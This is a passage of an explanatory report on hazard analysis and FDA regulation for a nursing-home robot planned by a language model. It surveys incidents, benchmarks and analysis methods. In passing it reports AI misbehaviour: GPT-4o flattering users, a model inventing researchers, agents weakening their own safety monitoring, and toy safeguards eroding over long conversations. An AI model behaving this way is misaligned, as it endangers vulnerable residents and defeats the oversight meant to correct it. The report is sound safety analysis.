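4. Fully autonomous action.

The second axis is how much harm a wrong output could cause if someone relies on it, from limited to severe. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is near the bottom and advising a patient on adjusting insulin is near the top, though both only provide information. Among autonomous actions, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

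The FDA looks at what an output does, whatever its wording, so adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an instruction less directive. A conversation can also become more directive as it goes on, if the software starts with general information and ends up telling the patient what to do.

For the example robot, the axes give roughly these positions:

| Function | Independence | Consequence of an error |
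|---|---|---|
| Tells a resident when lunch is | Non-directive information | Limited |
| Tells a dizzy resident to sit down and wait | Action-directing information | Possibly severe |
| Answers a call bell and decides whether to alert staff | Fully autonomous action | Severe if it misses an emergency |
| Fetches a cardigan | Fully autonomous action | Limited, unless the robot knocks someone over |
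| Hands over hot tea | Fully autonomous action | Moderate to severe |
| Hands over medicines after a nurse approves the delivery | Supervised action | Severe |
| Hands over medicines without approval | Fully autonomous action | Severe |

The paper applies only to functions that meet the definition of a medical device, and fetching a cardigan probably does not. But the same planner selects both the cardigan and the tablets, so a maker cannot easily test one function and ignore the other. The medicine rows also depend on what counts as supervision. A nurse packs the tablets in advance, but if nobody checks the delivery, the handover is closer to autonomous.

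In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) compares the framework to ISO 14971. The independence axis corresponds to probability of harm, because more independence means less oversight, and the other axis corresponds to severity. The comparison is helpful up to a point. Supervision affects whether someone catches a mistake, but the framework does not measure how often the planner makes one. Two robots could be at the same point on the grid even if one hands tea to sleeping residents a hundred times as often as the other. The maker still has to estimate the probability of such mistakes, P1.

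### Testing a device like a trainee doctor

The FDA notes that there may be too many possible inputs and outputs to test them all. It proposes an approach based on how doctors are assessed, since they qualify without being examined on every case they might meet. The maker would first run a large set of non-clinical tests, called benchmarking, and then confirm the results in realistic conditions. The maker would test the finished device, not just the foundation model inside it. For the example robot, this means testing the planner together with its instructions, skills and checks.

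A maker would choose among the ten benchmarking elements according to the device's intended use and risk. The right-hand column gives a possible application of each to the example robot.

| Element | What the FDA would look for | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-critical recognition | Timely escalation, without over- or under-reacting | A resident asks for water, then mentions chest pain |
| Scope and boundaries | Resistance to manipulation and drift, without over-refusal | A visitor asks for another resident's tablets |
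| Calibration and deferral | No false confidence; deferring to a clinician | Two residents have the same surname |
| Clinical knowledge | Guidelines, contraindications and drug interactions | A resident who needs thickened drinks asks for plain water |
| Information gathering | Follow-up questions before settling on an answer | A resident says only "My leg hurts" |
| Quantities and measurements | Correct doses and units; noticing implausible values | The packet label lists ten tablets, the schedule one |
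| Communication | Clear, empathetic language with no coercion | A resident refuses the tablets |
| Robustness | Stable results across repeats and rewordings | The same request in 20 wordings, many times each |
| Subgroup performance | Similar results across accents, dialects and literacy levels | A resident's speech is slurred after a stroke |
| Agentic conduct | Planning within safe limits, noticing tool errors, asking a person before irreversible actions | The gripper reports success but the cup is still on the table |

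The agentic element is the most relevant to a planner. The FDA uses "agentic" for systems that plan and carry out several steps or use external tools, and the example robot's skills work much like such tools. For a robot, it is hard to decide which actions count as irreversible. Swallowing a tablet and spilling a cup of tea both do, but a nurse who has to approve every drink will probably stop reading the requests.

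Device makers would have to set their methods and pass marks beforehand, and the experts who grade the answers would have to be independent of both the maker and the model developer. A language model could also do the grading if it met the same conditions. Where no single answer is correct, the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a clinical panel or with a median clinician. That would suit a request like "Help me get comfortable", which good nurses might handle in different ways.

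Benchmarks may not predict what happens in real use, so the second stage is clinical confirmation. The FDA lists five kinds, in rising order of rigour and patient exposure:

1. Retrospective evaluation on real patient inputs collected earlier.
2. Shadow deployment, where the device runs in a live setting but its outputs do not affect care.
3. Standardised interactions with actors trained to play patients.
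4. Clinicians' review of the device's performance on real cases.
5. A prospective clinical study, which could be a randomised trial.

Not every device would need a prospective study. For the example robot, shadow deployment would be an inexpensive way to find bad plans. The planner could receive real requests for a month and record what it would have done while staff did the work. But the robot never moves in shadow mode, so this would not test what happens when someone reaches for the cup or steps into the robot's path. Actors could help test those interactions, although healthy actors do not move or lose their balance like frail residents.

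### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after

The FDA is considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" in return for more monitoring once a device is in use. A maker could rerun benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watch for declining performance. The agency asks whether supervisory software could do some of this monitoring, though Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) points out that such software would also need evaluation.

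Innolitics, which sells services to device makers, proposed this trade at the 2024 advisory meeting and strongly supports it. It argues that a premarket study tests one version on one population months before launch, while monitoring catches failures that nobody could have predicted. Lenz is more doubtful that the trade will happen. The FDA said in older guidance that later data can sometimes fill gaps in premarket evidence, but in Lenz's experience it has been reluctant to allow this.

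The tea example illustrates this trade for a robot. At the rate assumed earlier, one cup over a sleeping resident per 100,000 commands, a premarket test of 10,000 commands has only about a 10% chance of producing the situation at all. The full fleet of 1,000 robots would produce it every two and a half days on average.

Innolitics makes a reasonable argument, because monitoring would find this hazard much sooner than any affordable test. But monitoring only helps if the robots record near misses. If the maker waits for injury reports, a resident has to be scalded before anyone learns about the problem. Accepting less testing in exchange for monitoring is much harder to defend for a robot that lifts people, because the first event could be a broken hip.

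It is also unclear who would monitor these devices. The FDA asks how to divide the work between manufacturers, clinicians, institutions and others, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working well, but that "that's not always happening". Owens's institution scrutinises its AI tools closely, but a nursing home may have nobody to do that.

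### A confidential file on the foundation model

A device maker often cannot see how its supplier trained or tested the foundation model. To address this, the FDA has suggested a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File. The model's developer would send the FDA confidential information about its architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare, its safeguards and its commitments to give notice of updates. Device makers could then refer to the file in their own submissions, with the developer's permission.

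The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each maker would still have to show that its own device is safe and effective. It would also leave a gap in the maker's risk analysis, because the information goes to the FDA's reviewers and not necessarily to the device maker. The example robot's maker could cite the file without having read it, and would still need its own agreement with the supplier to learn about failures that belong in its ISO 14971 risk management file.

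The FDA acknowledges that developers may have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make the files useful. A supplier with many medical customers might see a commercial advantage in filing, but one that sells a general-purpose model might not think it worthwhile for a few thousand robots.

### Objections and comments

Lenz's main criticism is that the FDA's paper does not explain how to write design inputs, the requirements a product must meet, for a device with varied outputs. Device makers normally write these first and derive their pass marks from them, and Lenz argues that the paper should have covered them before discussing risk or testing. "Responds appropriately to requests" is too vague to test. "Does not extend a hot drink towards a person whose eyes are closed" is testable, but a maker would need a great many requirements like it and would still miss some. Lenz also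 notes that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do, under new names.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA also does not explain which generative AI functions count as devices, how much evidence each region of the grid would need, or how the grid relates to the existing Classes I to III. Covington warns that formal policy could take years. The FDA issued its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and key guidance came only several years later. In the meantime, the FDA made policy through individual decisions, so the first makers to get a language-model planner cleared could strongly influence what it asks of later ones.

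Other lawyers have questioned whether the FDA has authority over devices that can do a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*.

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), filed on the last day, the US Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes for managing risk but not as a new classification system. The Chamber asks for objective criteria and worked examples, because two makers could otherwise place similar devices differently. It also warns that sharp boundaries on the grid would encourage companies to design around the categories instead of the actual risk.

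The Chamber prefers tests of specific tasks to broad claims of "competency". This seems right for a care robot, since a high average score across ten elements would give a nursing home little evidence that the robot hands tablets to the right person.

Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that healthcare provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because they see the companies as best placed to evaluate them. For the example robot, "the developer" could mean the robot's maker or the supplier of its language model. Under the FDA's proposal, it would be the robot's maker, which knows less about the model than the supplier does.

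### What is missing for a machine that can push, drop or lift

The FDA wrote the paper mainly with software in mind, and none of its ten benchmarking elements covers force, speed, grip or balance. The agency recognises that an agentic system may count as a device when it controls another medical device, but it proposes no separate framework for such systems and asks whether they need extra evaluation.

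The second axis also fits robots poorly. It measures the harm from relying on a wrong output, which assumes that somebody reads the output and acts on it. A sleeping resident has not relied on any output when the robot holds a cup of tea over them, and a resident whom the robot bumps in the corridor may not have been using the robot at all.

Existing electrical and mechanical safety standards cover some of what is missing, but a robot could pass those tests as well as tests of its planner and still be dangerous. The planner might score well on written scenarios, and the arm might stay within its force limits, yet the planner could send the robot past a resident just as she lets go of her walking frame. A light push that is harmless to a seated person could make her fall. To find such hazards, the maker has to test the planner and the body together, around people who move the way residents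 do.

The agentic element includes a human check before an irreversible action, which is hard to apply to lifting because a lift has no single moment when it becomes irreversible. Once the robot has raised someone off the bed, stopping is no longer safe by default. The stops that tripped as AIREC lowered its mannequin would have left a real patient partly suspended. A maker would need to define a safe way to finish or reverse the movement from every stage of the lift, and the FDA has not yet asked for evidence that a robot can do this.

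### Steps in the United Kingdom and Japan

In 2024 the UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, launched AI Airlock, a programme in which companies work with the regulator in a controlled setting to find out what evidence an AI device needs. One of the first projects, from Philips, used AI to write the summary of a radiology report. Its outputs can vary, as they can in a care robot that plans with a language model, but it doesn't raise the robot's physical problems. In 2025 the MHRA also set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

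Japan has concentrated on changes after approval. Since 2020, its IDATEN scheme has let a maker have a plan for future modifications confirmed in advance and then make them through a simpler notification. The example robot's maker could use this for changes it designs itself, such as a slower hand-over or a new check on the resident's name. A new language model would be harder to include, because the maker would have to describe the change and set limits on it before the supplier had released the model.

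## Incidents that a hazard analysis should learn from

Nobody seems to have publicly documented an injury, or even a near miss, caused by a language-model planner in a care robot in 2025 or 2026. This offers little reassurance, because there don't seem to be thousands of these robots working in nursing homes, or anybody counting their mistakes. The example robot's maker can still learn from incidents involving other machines that share a feature with the robot, such as wheels, a strong arm or a language model.

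### Why an empty record proves little

Few of these robots exist, so they have had little opportunity to cause injuries. If a robot carries out *n* commands without a scald, the true rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, the usual 95% upper limit. The tea example assumed one scald per two million commands. To show that the true rate is no higher than that, the maker would need about six million commands without a scald. The full fleet of 1,000 robots would take 150 days to carry out that many, and a pilot with ten robots would take 41 years.

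Qiu, Liu and Hao (2026), in *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care*, found that few studies systematically report failure modes or explain how staff should step in when the system is uncertain. Liu and colleagues at least gave a likely cause for their robot's six failed trials. A success rate alone would be much less useful because it would not distinguish a robot that did nothing from one that fetched the wrong medicine.

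Developers may dismiss strange failures as outliers or as not worth reporting. To change this, *Why Report Failed Interactions With Robots?!* (Axelsson, Reimann and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers write "vignettes", short first-person accounts of interactions that went wrong, and gives six from the researchers' own work. A vignette can't show how often a failure happens, but it can show that the failure is possible, which an analyst needs to know first.

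Minor bumps can also go unrecorded. *Nonverbal AI-Based Communication Robot for Staff in Disaster-Affected Care Facilities* reports no adverse events caused by the robot. But when staff rated "collisions with the robot" in the first phase, the median rating was 3 in the short-stay unit and 1 in the other two units. These ratings measure perceptions, not the number of collisions, but they may reflect contact that staff noticed and nobody considered an adverse event.

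### Collisions with mobile robots

The best-documented collision happened on the Arizona State University campus on 22 September 2023. A 73-year-old parking attendant waited for a Starship food-delivery robot to pass and then walked behind it. The robot suddenly reversed and knocked her down. The police report, *Starship Robot Vs Ped Incident* (Van Buhler, 2023), describes lower back pain and a cut about four inches long near her elbow. Camera footage shows the robot driving forward a few feet, reversing towards her again as she lay on the ground, and stopping before it hit her a second time.

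The cause is unclear. Earlier in the footage, the robot had backed up when a car tried to enter the parking garage, so reversing may have been its normal response to a vehicle. But Van Buhler saw no car or other obstacle in front of the robot when it hit the attendant. The attendant has since sued Starship. According to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026), her lawsuit alleges that the software and sensors were defective, and that a remote operator either failed to intervene or steered the robot into her.

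Someone who steps behind a robot that is driving away probably thinks that side is safe. In a nursing home, a robot could back away from a linen trolley and hit a resident who is using a walking frame. This hazard is easy to overlook because an engineer might regard backing away as cautious.

The dispute over the remote operator shows why the example robot should record whether the planner, a skill or a person started each movement. Without that record, its maker may never find the cause of a collision. Starship told police in Arizona that its own footage would be available about 24 hours after the robots returned to their dock. The police also had footage from two fixed cameras, but a resident's bedroom is unlikely to have any.

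Remote driving can also cause problems in care homes. In *Working with a robot in hospital and long-term care homes*, a study of staff experience, one supervisor recalled a family trying to drive a robot while staff were getting in its way. The supervisor saw this as a safety concern and thought the robot should stay stationary. Another participant described the space as tight. The example robot drives itself, but it would also have to pass people in corridors like these.

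### Force, falls and fright

A lawsuit against Figure AI, a US maker of humanoid robots, contains the most detailed claims about what a strong robot arm can do. Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, filed it in federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). Gruendel claims Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives. The company says it dismissed him for poor performance and that his claims are false.

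Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* describes a July 2025 impact test in which Gruendel allegedly measured a force 20 times the threshold of pain and calculated that it was more than twice what would fracture an adult skull. The lawsuit also alleges that a robot malfunctioned and punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in the steel door.

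Gruendel also alleges that when he joined, Figure had no formal safety procedures, incident reporting or risk assessment for its robots, and that he later worried about near misses nobody was tracking. He says the company approved an emergency stop button and then largely abandoned the project, and that it dropped another safety feature because someone disliked how it looked.

A hazard analyst should check the same things even if a court rejected every allegation. The example robot's arm may be strong enough to lift a full water jug, and a movement that is harmless at low speed can break a bone at high speed. The maker should measure the force of an impact at the highest speed the motors can reach, because the arm might exceed the software's speed limit during a malfunction.

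A person can also get hurt while trying to help a robot. In February 2026, Futurism reported on a video of a man who grabbed a G1 humanoid robot to stop it from tipping over and got a bloody nose. Eren Chen, who shared the video, blamed control software that had learned to do whatever it took to stand up after a fall. Chen says he works for another robotics company, Booster Robotics, and only he has given this explanation. It is at least plausible, because AIREC's simpler reward produced similarly careless movements in simulation. A care assistant could be hurt the same way if she grabbed the example robot's arm to save a falling cup.

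A robot can also harm someone without touching them. In Macau in March 2026, a woman looking at her phone suddenly noticed a humanoid robot behind her. The robot did not touch her, but she felt unwell and needed hospital treatment, according to CBS News' *Woman hospitalized after being startled by humanoid robot*. A man was operating the robot as a test. This still counts as harm under ISO 14971, and a frail resident startled this way could also fall. A hazard list that covers only collisions would miss the risk of startling someone, which might be higher with a very quiet robot.

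### Outside control of a hospital fleet

Hospitals use Aethon's TUG robots, which a central server controls. In 2022, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Aethon TUG Home Base Server*, an advisory on five security flaws in that server. One flaw, which CISA rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, let an attacker connect without logging in and take control of the robots. Another let an attacker add users with administrator rights.

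Nobody is known to have used these flaws. The security company Cynerio found them in December and began working with Aethon in January through CISA's disclosure process, according to CyberScoop's *Hospital hallway robots get patches for potentially serious bugs*. Aethon fixed them in version 24 of the software and checked that every site had active firewalls and up-to-date software.

The example robots could have the same weakness, and a central server would make it worse because a single break-in could affect all 1,000 robots. An attacker who could call skills directly would bypass the planner and any check that runs before a skill call. P1, the probability of a hazardous situation, is especially hard to estimate here because an attacker chooses when to act. A year without attacks is therefore much weaker evidence of a low P1 than a year without motor failures is.

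### Wrong answers and misheard names

Two of Axelsson and colleagues' vignettes show how a spoken exchange could go wrong in a nursing home, though neither happened in one. In the first, researchers building a robot for public transport tried using a language model to answer unexpected questions. When they asked why the robot was in the vehicle, it made up details about the experiment and gave plausible names and email addresses for researchers who did not exist.

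The team had given the model the background it needed for its role and told it not to make up details about the experiment. In the end they had a human operator type the answers, which caused long delays. They did this because the model was there to handle questions nobody had foreseen, and they could not write instructions for all of them. The example robot's maker faces the same problem. A resident who asks "Has the doctor changed my tablets?" might get a confident answer that nobody on the staff has given.

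In the second vignette, a robot for interviewing patients repeatedly failed to recognize the spoken names of a researcher and several international colleagues during the final tests before a demonstration. They laughed at first but then became frustrated. If the example robot got a name wrong, it could deliver one resident's medicines to another. The error would also affect some residents more than others, depending on their names and how they pronounced them.

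Long conversations are another hazard. In November 2025, the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published tests of talking toys. A teddy bear called Kumma told testers where to find knives and matches and discussed sexual topics, and its safeguards weakened as conversations went on. Its maker, FoloToy, took it off sale and brought it back later that month after a safety review. A lonely resident might talk to the example robot all afternoon, so a test that starts a new conversation for every request could miss this hazard.

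### Behaviour that changed after an update

Tessa was a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association offered to people at risk of an eating disorder. Researchers had written its answers in advance and tested the chatbot in a randomised trial. In May 2023, an activist reported that Tessa had given her advice on cutting calories and losing weight, which can make an eating disorder worse. The association took it offline.

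Cass, the company that ran Tessa, told NPR it had added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI. The association's chief executive said it had not approved the change. The trial had tested the earlier version, so it was no longer good evidence about what users were getting, and the association, whose name was on the chatbot, apparently didn't know this. The example robot's maker could end up in the same position if its language model supplier changed the model overnight.

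Even a model's developer can miss a change in its behaviour, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. OpenAI finished releasing an update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later because the model had become too eager to please. By OpenAI's own account, the new version could validate doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions. The usual tests had looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the update. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update despite their concerns.

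OpenAI made this change in ChatGPT, so it probably wouldn't have affected a robot that called a fixed, dated version of GPT-4o, the model in Liu and colleagues' robot. But a planner that is too agreeable could be more dangerous than a chatbot. If a resident who should not walk alone insists that she feels fine and asks the robot to move her walking frame closer, a planner whose training rewarded pleasing answers might do it without calling a nurse.

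A planner might also interfere with the checks on it. In October 2026, ABC News reported that some of OpenAI's agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken their safety monitoring.

### Robots that stop working

Surgical robots have a long record of failing during a task. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Raman, 2015) examined 10,624 reports that the FDA received between 2000 and 2013. About three-quarters of them (8,061) were reports of device malfunctions, and the reports also included 144 deaths and 1,391 injuries. The rate of deaths and injuries stayed fairly constant from 2007 on, at about 83 per 100,000 procedures.

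These figures are old and cover machines that surgeons control, so we can't use them to make an estimate for a care robot. A report to the FDA doesn't prove that the device caused the injury. The interruptions are more useful to a hazard analyst. In 1,104 of the events, the surgical team had to restart the system, finish the operation without the robot or postpone it. Finishing without the robot was the most common of these, at 7.3% of all reports.

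An operating theatre has a trained team that can take over from a robot within moments. At three in the morning, a nursing home may have one care assistant for the whole floor, and she may be in another resident's room when the robot stops with a hot cup in its gripper. Even staff who are nearby may not know what to do. In the study of care-home staff, one educator suggested a central phone number for problems with the robots, so that staff would not have to wait for one of the robots' main users to find out what to do.

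A robot can also stop working for good. Moxie was a small companion robot for children that cost about $800 and depended on a language model in the cloud. In December 2024 its maker, Embodied, announced that it was closing because a funding round had fallen through, and warned owners that their robots would stop working. Some parents had to explain this to upset children. Embodied later released software that let owners with some technical skill run Moxie from their own computers.

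Losing a companion robot could be just as hard on a lonely resident, especially one with dementia who doesn't understand why it no longer answers. For the example robot, the greater danger is that the home has come to depend on it. If managers cut a night shift because the robot answers call bells, and the supplier then withdraws the language model, bells could go unanswered throughout the building. The maker should therefore list the loss of the whole service as a hazard, alongside harmful actions by the robot.

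### What incident databases leave out

Incident records rarely identify the software that was running. The FDA's form for reporting problems with medical devices has fields such as device model, serial number and lot number, which identify the robot but not the version of its language model. A nurse who reports a bad handover probably won't know which version was in use. If the supplier has changed the language model twice since the robot was delivered, an analyst can't tell whether ten similar reports describe one fault or several.

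The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a public monitor that collects news about AI incidents. One entry, *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026), describes a humanoid that collided with an elderly spectator in Chengdu. It attributes the injury to a malfunction but does not identify the faulty part, the software version or how long the robot had been in use. The same entry also covers a robot that fell over on a stage in Shenzhen, so counting entries does not give the number of injuries.

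The OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026) reports that a robot performing martial arts at a museum kicked a five-year-old girl in the face and that she lost four teeth. If this is accurate, it is one of the worst injuries on record from a humanoid at a public event. However, AI generates the summaries in the OECD's monitor, and the OECD warns readers not to treat them as its official view. An analyst should therefore find a first-hand account before using an entry like this as evidence of a cause.

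Public events are also more likely to be reported. The events in Macau, Chengdu and the museum all happened in front of bystanders, and several involved humanoids, which attract more attention than a cart with an arm. A robot that frightens a resident alone in her room at night is much less likely to make the news, and she may not be able to describe what happened.

Even a well-documented injury can be hard to find. The Arizona police filed the delivery robot collision under "Injured/Ill Person" and marked it as an information report with no crime. They released the report in July 2026, almost three years later. Someone searching a database of medical device problems would not have found it, because a food-delivery robot is not a medical device.

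A robot's legal status determines whether anyone has to report an incident. US makers of medical devices must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. The maker of a robot that fetches objects but is not a medical device has no such duty. Consumer-product law requires companies to report some dangerous defects, but an incident in which a robot almost drops a cup on someone would rarely qualify. Two makers using the same planner could therefore have very different public records, and the one with fewer reports would not necessarily have the safer robot.

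Incident databases also don't record total hours of use, so nobody can calculate an incident rate from their reports. Ten injuries would be alarming over 10,000 hours, but over 100 million hours that might be a better record than human carers have. Raman could give a rate for surgical robots because there was an estimate of the number of procedures. Public records have no such figure for care robots, though a manufacturer could count the commands and hours of its own fleet.

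### From incidents to hazards

The table shows what each incident adds to the example robot's hazard list. Some entries are hazardous situations or contributing events, not hazards in the strict sense.

| Incident | Cause, as far as known | What to add for the example robot |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot knocks down a parking attendant | Disputed: software, sensors or remote operator | The robot reverses into someone who has walked behind it |
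| Family drives a robot among care-home staff | Remote driving in a tight space | Someone steers the robot remotely in a crowded corridor |
| Humanoid punches a refrigerator (alleged) | Malfunction, according to the lawsuit | The arm moves fast enough to break a bone |
| Man hurt while steadying a humanoid | Possibly software trained to stand up at any cost | The robot keeps moving while someone holds it |
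| Woman startled in Macau | Robot came up behind her | A resident falls or becomes ill from fright |
| Security flaws in TUG robots | Server accepted commands without a login | An outsider controls the whole fleet |
| Transport robot makes up answers | Language model filled gaps in its information | Someone acts on false information about care |
| Interview robot can't understand names | Speech recognition | Medicines go to the wrong resident |
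| Talking bear discusses knives and matches | Safeguards weakened over long conversations | The planner accepts an unsafe request late in the day |
| Tessa gives dieting advice | Operator added a generative feature | A supplier's change makes earlier tests invalid |
| GPT-4o becomes too agreeable | Update passed tests that did not measure flattery | The planner gives in when a resident insists on something unsafe |
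| Surgical robots fail during operations | Various malfunctions | The robot stops partway through a task with nobody nearby |
| Moxie's maker closes | Funding fell through | Residents lose a service they depend on |

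## Setting the limits of use and finding the hazards

Past incidents supply only part of a hazard list, because they involve other machines in other places. The maker has to find the rest by analysing its own robot. The maker first writes down what the robot is for, to set boundaries for the search.

### An intended use for a robot that accepts any request

An infusion pump does one job, so its maker can state the intended use in a sentence or two. The example robot's maker can't list every request, but the robot can act only through its skills. The maker can therefore limit what the robot does, for whom, where and with which objects, whatever people say to it. A first draft might look like this:

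| Question | First draft |
|---|---|
| Who may give commands? | Residents and visitors can ask for everyday items, drinks and help. Only staff can send medicines. |
| Whom may it serve? | Residents who are awake and can take an object from the gripper |
| Where may it go? | Mapped bedrooms, lounges and corridors, but not bathrooms or stairwells |
| What may it carry? | Listed items such as cups, clothes, books and sealed medicine packets, but no cleaning products, blades or loose tablets |
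| Which skills may it use? | Go to a room, find, pick up, put down, hand over, alert staff. It never lifts or supports a person. |
| What must it pass to staff? | Pain, falls and distress; questions about symptoms, medicines or diet; anything outside these limits |

The line that lets visitors ask for drinks turns out to be a mistake, as the worked example below shows.

The draft excludes cleaning products because current models handle them badly. Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Jump In*, had 12 models control a simulated robot arm in 91 household scenes where following the instruction would cause harm. In the poisoning scenes, the models were told to put a closed medicine bottle or a cleaning product next to food, or within reach of a baby or a kitten. They did so in 61.1% of these episodes and refused in 6.7%. They mentioned the hazard in only 7.8%. In a nursing home,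 a robot could leave descaler beside the tea of a resident with dementia. If cleaning products are excluded, the robot only has to recognise the bottle, and the planner doesn't have to work out why it is dangerous.

The maker also can't rely on a limit such as "declines unsafe requests". In tests by Chang and colleagues, ten of the 12 models identified more than 87% of the harmful instructions as risky when asked, but only two refused on safety grounds in more than 70% of episodes when controlling the arm. GPT-6 Astra, for example, classified closing a microwave door near a cat as risky. When it controlled the arm, it planned to keep clear of the cat but closed the door and hit the cat.

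The tests used tabletop scenes in a simulator and defined "harm" as objects reaching a dangerous arrangement, so the percentages don't apply to a nursing home. However, the gap between recognising a danger and avoiding it probably exists there too.

Tight limits can make the robot less useful. If it passes most requests to staff, it does little more than a call bell would, and residents may stop using it. The maker could start with a short list of objects and rooms and extend it as evidence builds up, repeating the analysis for each addition.

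### Foreseeable misuse in a nursing home

In a nursing home, much of the misuse of a care robot comes from illness or kindness rather than carelessness. A resident with dementia may ask the robot for her coat and shoes so that she can go home to a house she sold years ago. Fetching a coat is within the intended use, but here it could help her walk out into the cold.

Requests from confused residents can also be vague. Chang and colleagues replaced the name of a dangerous object in some instructions with a colour, a position or a general word. Of the scenes each model had refused in the original wording, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon each still refused at least 92%. GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, refused 36%, and Kimi K3 refused 17%. A resident who struggles to find words might ask for "the brown thing over there" several times a day, so choosing a cheaper planner could make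 this hazard much worse.

Requests can conflict, for example when a resident says she doesn't want her tea and her son tells the robot to give it to her anyway. The description of intended use needs to set an order of priority for such cases. A sensible order is that anybody can stop the robot, a resident's refusal outranks a visitor's request, and staff settle everything else. Visitors' requests need particular attention in the analysis because visitors speak confidently and may not know the care plan.

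People may also trust the robot too much. A visitor may assume that a nursing home's robot knows what each resident can eat. A resident might believe the robot has called for help when it has only said something reassuring. Qiu and colleagues note that uncertainty about a robot's current state can cause interactions to fail, and that some developers add screens or status lights to show whether the robot is listening or waiting for confirmation.

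Residents will also ask a robot about the tablets it brings. Developers commonly instruct the language model not to give medical advice, according to Qiu and colleagues, and one team restricted a robot's answers to approved hospital sources. These measures work best when a question is clearly medical. "Can I have my evening tablets now?" is both a delivery request and a medical question, so the example robot should pass it to a nurse.

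Finally, someone might deliberately word a request to get the model to ignore its limits, and the maker should treat this as foreseeable too.

### Four ways to search for hazards

In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists the parts and writes down how each could fail and what would happen next. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through the intended operation step by step, applying guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to prompt ideas about what could go differently.

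SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design) adapts HAZOP to computer-based systems. Its five guide words are omission, commission, early, late and value. Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues reworded them for robots in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026). For instance, "commission" means the robot acts without a valid trigger, and "value" covers wrong data or excessive force.

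System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a control problem. The analyst looks at who or what gives each command, what information that person or system acts on, and when the command would be unsafe. *STPA Primer* explains that STPA covers both accidents in which a component fails and accidents in which components interact unsafely.

| Method | The analyst examines | Example of what it finds | What it tends to miss |
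|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA | Each part and how it can fail | A worn gripper pad lets a cup slip | Harm that occurs when every part works |
| HAZOP | Each step, using general guide words | The arm reaches further than intended | Some software behaviour and human misunderstandings |
| SHARD | Each service or flow of data, using five guide words | The robot offers tea before the resident is awake | Tasks that are missing from the design description |
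| STPA | Each command and the information behind it | The robot delivers a drink correctly to someone who must not have it | People and systems left out of the control diagram |

There is modest evidence that STPA finds more than other methods. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) compared three methods on safety-critical software. Participants using STPA scored 12% higher for effectiveness than those using FMEA, and 21% higher than those using fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to its causes. The STPA group also took 22 minutes longer on average than the FMEA group. The extra time may be worthwhile for a robot that works with frail people, but the study did not involve robots or language models.

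A maker can use more than one method. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017), a study of automated cars, concludes that STPA and the car industry's usual hazard analysis complement each other. The example robot still needs an FMEA for its gripper, brakes and battery, but STPA is the best starting point for the planner because the planner only gives commands.

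### How two analyses changed MammoBot

MammoBot is a research prototype with two robot arms that support a patient's upper body during a breast X-ray. It is for patients who can't hold the required positions themselves. Radiographers can't support these patients during the X-ray because of the radiation. Like a care robot, MammoBot touches people who may be weak, anxious or unable to move away.

Stefanakos and colleagues held workshops before doing any hazard analysis. Radiographers described the normal procedure, roboticists explained what the arms could do, and representatives of the UK's Spinal Injuries Association described the physical and psychological difficulties of positioning. The team turned these accounts into a flow diagram with eight main steps, from starting the system to releasing the patient, and wrote 19 requirements.

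The team then applied the SHARD guide words to each action and decision in the diagram, leaving out words that made no sense for a step. For example, "early" at the release step meant that the arms let go before the patient was stable, a hazard the team rated "high". For each deviation, they recorded possible causes, effects, existing protection and a recommended change.

For STPA, the team looked only at what people might do, because SHARD had already covered technical faults. The team listed 35 unsafe actions by radiographers or patients, such as approving a movement without checking the safety margins or being too afraid to report discomfort. It also listed seven errors that could happen at any step, including trusting the automation too much and acting too early or too late. Many of the hazards could occur without a broken component, through bad timing or misreading what the system was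 doing.

The analyses led the team to tighten all 19 requirements and add eight. The first requirement was originally that the robot respond to a radiographer's command in under a second. Now the robot carries out a command only when start-up is complete, the patient's posture is valid and the patient is ready, and the one-second limit applies after those checks. The added requirements include waiting for a minimum period after any change of posture, and checking posture, planned movement and patient readiness again after an interruption.

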